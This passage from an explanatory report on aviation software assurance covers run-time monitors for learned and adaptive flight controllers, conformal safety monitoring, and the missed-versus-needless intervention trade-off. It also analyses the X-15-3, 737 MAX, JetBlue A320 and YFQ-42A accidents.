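A learned controller is even harder to monitor if it uses a camera, because the monitor cannot easily tell whether the network has misread an image. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes placing the network among monitors that look for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* cites neural-network taxiing, the task in the TaxiNet problem, as one of the successes of run-time assurance.

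For taxiing, the monitor could use satellite navigation. A position accurate to 10 ft may be too coarse for steering along the centre line, but it is good enough to detect that the aircraft is about to leave a wide taxiway. The fallback is also easy, because an aircraft on the ground can brake. Success at taxiing is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would work in flight, when the aircraft cannot stop.

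*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from simulated failures when to alert a test pilot, whereas the monitors described so far need a formula for the limit and a prediction of the recovery. In the paper's example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact response is uncertain. The run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alert has to come at least 0.25 seconds before that.

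The team simulated aircraft with randomly chosen characteristics until it had 50 unsafe runs. From the last three sensor readings, the software predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then scores the risk by whether that state is closer to those in the unsafe runs or the safe ones. The threshold for an alert comes from conformal prediction, a method that relies on ranking. If a new unsafe run comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking. A threshold that catches 46 of the 50 will therefore catch the new run with a probability of at least

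46 ÷ 51 ≈ 90%

The guarantee holds regardless of how good the prediction is, though a poor prediction leads to more false alerts. The lowest miss rate the method can usefully guarantee depends on the number of unsafe runs. With 50 unsafe runs, it is 1/51, or about 2%, and guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes 999.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 simulated runs. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor seldom raised an alert on safe runs. A simpler score used only the size of the predicted sideways acceleration, with an alert threshold set by the same conformal method. It separated safe runs from unsafe ones at least as well as the learned score. The learned score is therefore most useful where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula, for instance when the limit reflects a pilot's judgement.

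All the tests were in simulation, and the guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the simulated range. If its rudder is stronger than any simulated aircraft's, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. A quarter of a second is very little time for a pilot to notice an alert and respond, though it might be enough for an automatic fallback.

### Missed and needless interventions

A monitor that acts earlier misses fewer dangerous descents but interrupts more harmless ones. Suppose the target-following aircraft's monitor predicts the lowest point of a recovery with a standard error of 30 ft, and takes over when that predicted point is within a set margin of the floor. Left alone, the main controller also levels off safely from ordinary descents. During those, the smallest predicted margin averages 120 ft, with a standard deviation of 40 ft. If both quantities follow a normal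 distribution:

| Margin at which the monitor acts | Recoveries that still break the floor | Harmless descents interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30 ft | 16% | 1.2% |
| 60 ft | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 90 ft | 0.1% | 23% |

The company needs a better prediction to reduce both misses and needless interruptions, because moving the margin reduces one at the expense of the other. Airbus faced the same trade-off when setting the threshold of its landing interlock. If the prediction's standard error falls to 15 ft, a margin of 30 ft gives 2.3% misses and interrupts only 1.2% of harmless descents. Auto GCAS improved in this way. After 2010, engineers adjusted its path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that they both widened the protection and reduced the potential for needless interventions.

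The right balance between missed and needless interventions depends on who is aboard. A needless 5 g pull-up may ruin a fighter pilot's mission or hurt an unprepared passenger. On an uncrewed aircraft, it usually interrupts tracking for only a few seconds, so the company can accept many more needless interventions to avoid one miss. It should still count them, because a controller that spends half the sortie in fallback may be safe but useless to the customer.

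The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returns control at the height where it took over, the main controller may immediately descend again, and the two can alternate indefinitely. The company could require the aircraft to reach level flight and climb 200 ft before the main controller resumes.

### What can defeat a monitor

A monitor with wrong data can act too late or not at all. If the altimeter reads 300 ft too high, a monitor set to act at 1,206 ft takes over at a true altitude of 906 ft, already below the floor. Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, so it cannot protect the aircraft from a hill that is missing from the database.

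The ASTM architecture includes an input manager, which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses them. The company could compare the altimeter reading with heights from satellite navigation and a downward-pointing radar. When the sources disagree, Auto GCAS can follow its first requirement and leave the pilot in control. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance which reading to trust. It is often safer to trust the lowest reading and climb.

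**Conflicting limits.** Guardrails combines several limits by taking the smallest of their safety functions, so the result depends only on the closest limit. A single fallback must then satisfy all of them. The level turn did this in the flights because it moved the aircraft away from the fence without approaching the floor or ceiling. A single fallback may not be enough if the target-following aircraft is approaching rising ground with another aircraft overhead, because climbing risks hitting the other aircraft and flying level risks hitting the hill.

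Nagarajan and colleagues say the standard requires a clear order of priority among monitors, so that the switch never receives contradictory instructions. But this order can't provide a safe manoeuvre when none is left. It is better for the monitor to check whether at least one manoeuvre satisfies every limit, and to act before none does. Nagarajan and colleagues list the choice between several monitors and fallbacks as a problem that needs more research.

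**Errors in the monitor itself.** A monitor can fail because it was given the wrong limit or because its code checks the limit incorrectly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. A compiler translates each monitor into C, and the paper's tool tries to prove that the C code behaves exactly as the monitor specifies. The tool exposed several bugs in the compiler. In one, the C code for a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of the specified 0. A monitor that used this function to detect a climb could have treated level flight as climbing.

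The proof covers one generated program at a time, which is much easier than verifying the compiler or a large network. The proof can't show that the limit itself is right, for example that it should be a height above the ground rather than above sea level.

A monitor can protect only against what it measures or predicts, as the Have Leash team found with jet wash. In some of the Guardrails flight tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the monitor's limits covered this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the airflow.

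Losing speed would also make the target-following aircraft's altitude monitor unreliable. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 60 knots in level flight needs about 85 knots to produce 2 g. If it slows to 75 knots, the fallback cannot produce the 2 g pull-up that the 1,206 ft figure assumes, even if the monitor's code and sensors work perfectly. The company could add a minimum speed of 85 knots, but an aircraft usually regains speed by lowering its nose, which takes it towards the altitude floor. Testers would then have to repeat the recoveries from low speed with both limits active.

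## What accidents have shown

Accidents show which combinations of conditions testers missed, or found but left unresolved. Of the four cases here, only the X-15-3 is known to have had adaptive software, and none is known to have involved learned software.

| Event | Kind of software | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| X-15-3, November 1967 | Adaptive | Pilot died; aircraft lost |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s, October 2018 and March 2019 | Conventional | 346 people died |
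| JetBlue Airbus A320, October 2025 | Conventional | 22 minor injuries |
| YFQ-42A, April 2026 | Unclear; a newly designed autopilot | Aircraft lost; nobody hurt |

### The X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that climbed from dense air almost into space and glided back in about 12 minutes. A tail movement that pitches the aircraft sharply at low altitude does almost nothing at 250,000 ft, so a fixed gain suits only part of the flight. The third X-15 therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised each gain until the control surfaces began to tremble, the first sign of instability, and tried to hold it there. Pilots preferred the MH-96 to the fixed-gain system during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

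Engineers tested the idea on an F-101 fighter, then connected the real electronics to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's controls while a computer calculated the aircraft's motion. This closed-loop test exposed problems that the F-101 had not, such as the greater play in the X-15's linkages. It also exposed a weakness that mattered in 1967. The tail surfaces could move at only 26° per second, so a swing from 15° one way to 15° the other took

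30 ÷ 26 ≈ 1.15 seconds

If the controller reversed its command before the surfaces had finished moving, they fell behind. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave them no room to move for roll. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. Large signals had hidden the trembling that the controller monitored, so it kept raising a gain that was already too high.

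Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events on the aircraft's 65th and last flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 ft |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | The pilot, Michael Adams, reports malfunction lights |
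| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The controller starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams had probably misread an instrument that worked in two modes. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would have prevented the final oscillation, and that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

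The controller had a correctness fault, since it was supposed to hold the gain at the edge of stability but failed to when its signals saturated. The arcing was an unwanted side effect of equipment that had nothing to do with flying the aircraft. A ground test at low pressure might have revealed the arcing, but managers did not require environmental tests for equipment they considered non-critical.

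Tests had already found the weakness behind the X-15-3's oscillation. A monitor could have detected control surfaces moving back and forth at full rate and switched the system to a fixed gain. The aircraft had automatic monitors, but they checked for failed electronic parts. It broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, so a better monitor might still have acted too late.

### Would a modern adaptive controller have survived?

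In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the 1967 X-15 crash using a model of the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15° off its heading, left the planned path near its peak altitude and went into a spin, and the controller's gains began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the recovery from it by the pilot, Michael Adams.

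They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability proof allows for weakened control surfaces and limits on how far they can move. The new controller completed the flight under the same conditions. From this they conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with a modern controller.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. They assumed that the disturbance caused an 80% loss, and they designed the new controller to cope with that kind of loss. The proof covers limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but the accident also involved a limit on how fast they can move. The simulation used a simple control loop in place of the pilot, so it could not include a misread instrument. Their longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious about the cause, describing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led"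 to the instability.

The reanalysis is more useful as a test design. Engineers can weaken one control surface in simulation, leave the other intact, and see whether adaptation helps or makes matters worse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. It activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted when the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold. Pilots could stop it with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

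On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines what happened next, based on preliminary accident reports.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right. In about the last six minutes, MCAS commanded nose-down trim more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few commands. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the two sensors differed by about 59°. The crew cut off the electric trim, as the procedure requires, but the stabiliser was still partly nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim appears to have been working again, and MCAS then moved the stabiliser further nose-down.

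Nothing in this account suggests that the MCAS code departed from its requirements. The fault was in the requirements themselves, which equated a high sensor reading with the nose being too high, much as the software in the Warsaw accident equated compressed shock absorbers with being on the ground. Checking the code more thoroughly would therefore not have helped.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

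Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS operation as a hazard, so this was not a case that nobody thought of. It classified the hazard as only "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would:

- recognise the movement readily from the turning trim wheel, the change of flight path or the force on the controls
- counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength
- trim away the extra force immediately
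- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in an engineering simulator, where the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to work out which problem to deal with first.

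The "major" classification depended heavily on the crew. Suppose a false reading activates MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the usual ceiling for a major failure, and one crew in ten fails to recover. The crash rate is then

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per hour

or one in a million, which is 1,000 times the usual ceiling for a catastrophic failure. To meet that ceiling, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail.

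Boeing could have better tested its assumption about how crews would respond by putting them in a simulator without telling them what to expect, then feeding in a false angle of attack with all its alerts. If one crew in ten would lose control, a test of 30 crews would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). Showing that no more than one in 10,000 would fail takes about 30,000 crews, by the 3/n rule. This kind of test can therefore reveal that the assumption is wrong, but confirming it would take too many crews to be practical. That is a good reason to depend less on the crew, for example by comparing the two sensors before moving the stabiliser.

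The procedure worked on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew had the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But that crew first saw several nose-down movements and switched the trim back on once. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure with instructions to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months later. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly consider every alert the pilots might receive at the same time.

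### The A320 upset and recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising on autopilot when its nose dropped for four to five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 ft in smooth air, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report as cited in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. A test that checked only altitude might have passed this flight, since losing 100 ft matters little in cruise. The danger was probably the sudden movement, so the test also needs a limit on vertical acceleration.

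The A320's Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs) turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. After an in-flight upset caused injuries on one of its A320s, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to the defect report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. In a preliminary account, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) says the upset likely happened while control was passing from one ELAC to another.

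FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports Airbus's preliminary finding that "intense solar radiation" may have caused the malfunction. A particle that hits a memory chip can flip a bit, one of the zeros and ones that make up a stored number. If the computer stores an elevator command of 2° as 00000010, flipping the bit worth 64 turns it into 66°. Software can guard against this by comparing several copies of a number, storing extra bits that reveal an error, or rejecting impossible jumps in value. A software version is vulnerable if it lacks one of these checks or uses the number before the check has finished.

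It remains unclear which of these, if any, happened on the A320, but the remedy suggests that the software mattered. According to SIDC's *Single event upset*, airlines had updated the vast majority of the aircraft or returned them to a safe software version by 1 December. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, put the affected fleet at around 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a simple update in the cockpit. If changing the software was enough on those aircraft, their computers were safe with at least one version.

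The radiation explanation is disputed. Visual Approach's newsletter *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* points out that there was no intense solar radiation on 30 October, and that a real radiation storm two weeks later caused no reported upsets. This is a good argument against a solar storm as the trigger, but it does not rule out radiation, because cosmic rays reach cruising altitude every day and a single particle can flip a bit. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that lawyers for three passengers contrast Airbus's explanation with the French one. Both could be true, since corrupted data might make one computer fail and another take over.

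If Airbus is right, the fault was probably one of correctness, because radiation in flight is foreseeable. But it was a fault of intent if the requirements did not call for protection against this kind of corruption.

Testers can look for such faults by fault injection. They run the flight computer with a simulated aircraft, flip bits in its memory at random and see what the aircraft does. Suppose 30,000 flips cause no dangerous movement. The upper limit is then one dangerous movement per 10,000 flips. If a flip happens once in 10,000 flight hours, the limit on dangerous movements is

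0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001 per hour

or 10⁻⁸, which is low enough for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one. The result applies only to the version tested, and it is unclear whether anyone had tested the vulnerable one in this way.

### The YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed aircraft. One crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company blamed the crash on a problem with an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

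Flights resumed after safety reviews and changes to the software. Ryan gives no details of the changes and cites no independent report, and it is unclear whether one exists.

An invented example shows why the calculation matters. Suppose an aircraft weighs 10,000 lb and its centre of gravity is half a foot further back than the autopilot assumes. The weight then produces an unexpected nose-up turning effect of

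10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 ft-lb

A tail 15 ft behind the centre of gravity would need about 333 lb of extra force to cancel the nose-up moment. An autopilot can correct some of this error when it senses the nose rising, but just after take-off the aircraft is slow, so its tail produces less force, and it has little height in which to recover.

The aircraft type had been flying since August 2025, so its earlier flights evidently did not expose the fault. A suitable test would simulate take-offs across the full range of weights and fuel loads. Testers should measure the weight and balance of the real aircraft, because the simulated take-off will look normal if the simulator and the autopilot share the same wrong figures.

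The public explanation is too brief to show whether the requirements contained the wrong formula (a fault of intent) or the code miscalculated the right one (a fault of correctness). The crash also provides little evidence about learned or adaptive software until the company explains what kind of autopilot was in use.

### What accident records leave out

There are very few accidents to learn from. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the loss of the X-15-3 the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have used adaptive control, so the lack of other fatal accidents does not show that it is safe.

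The X-15-3 crash does not show that adaptive control is especially dangerous. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them in the adaptive aircraft. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the programme's one fatal accident would have had a 33% chance of happening to the adaptive aircraft (65/199). That aircraft also flew for only about 13 hours in total, at about 12 minutes per flight.

Many explanations of accidents come from parties with a stake in the outcome. General Atomics wants to sell the YFQ-42A, Airbus wants to defend its fleet, and the passengers' lawyers want damages. Any of them may be right, and a manufacturer usually has the best data about its own aircraft. But outsiders cannot check a conclusion without seeing the flight data and the faulty code, and the published accounts of the YFQ-42A crash include neither.

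**Near misses.** Just as counts of saves by ground-collision avoidance leave out the failures, accident records leave out the recoveries. The captain of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight told an engineer afterward about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's summary of that conversation does not mention the repeated nose-down movements, which were the best warning of the crash that followed.

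On the X-15-3 research aircraft, eight electronic parts failed without affecting the flying, and only maintenance technicians noticed. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to report a strange movement, so its operators should have a computer search every flight log for large or repeated corrections, including logs from flights that ended normally.

After an accident, the missing test looks more obvious than it was, because investigators know which fault to simulate. Engineers testing the software beforehand have to choose among many. If they list 20 kinds of fault, each with ten severities and ten possible starting times, they have 2,000 single faults to try and about two million pairs.

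A fairer question is whether people already knew enough to run the test. NASA had seen the X-15's tail surfaces lag in the simulator, and Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS operation as a hazard, so both had good reason to test further. Arcing in the wing-tip motor was harder to foresee, but a general rule requiring low-pressure tests of everything aboard would have covered the motor even if nobody foresaw the problem.
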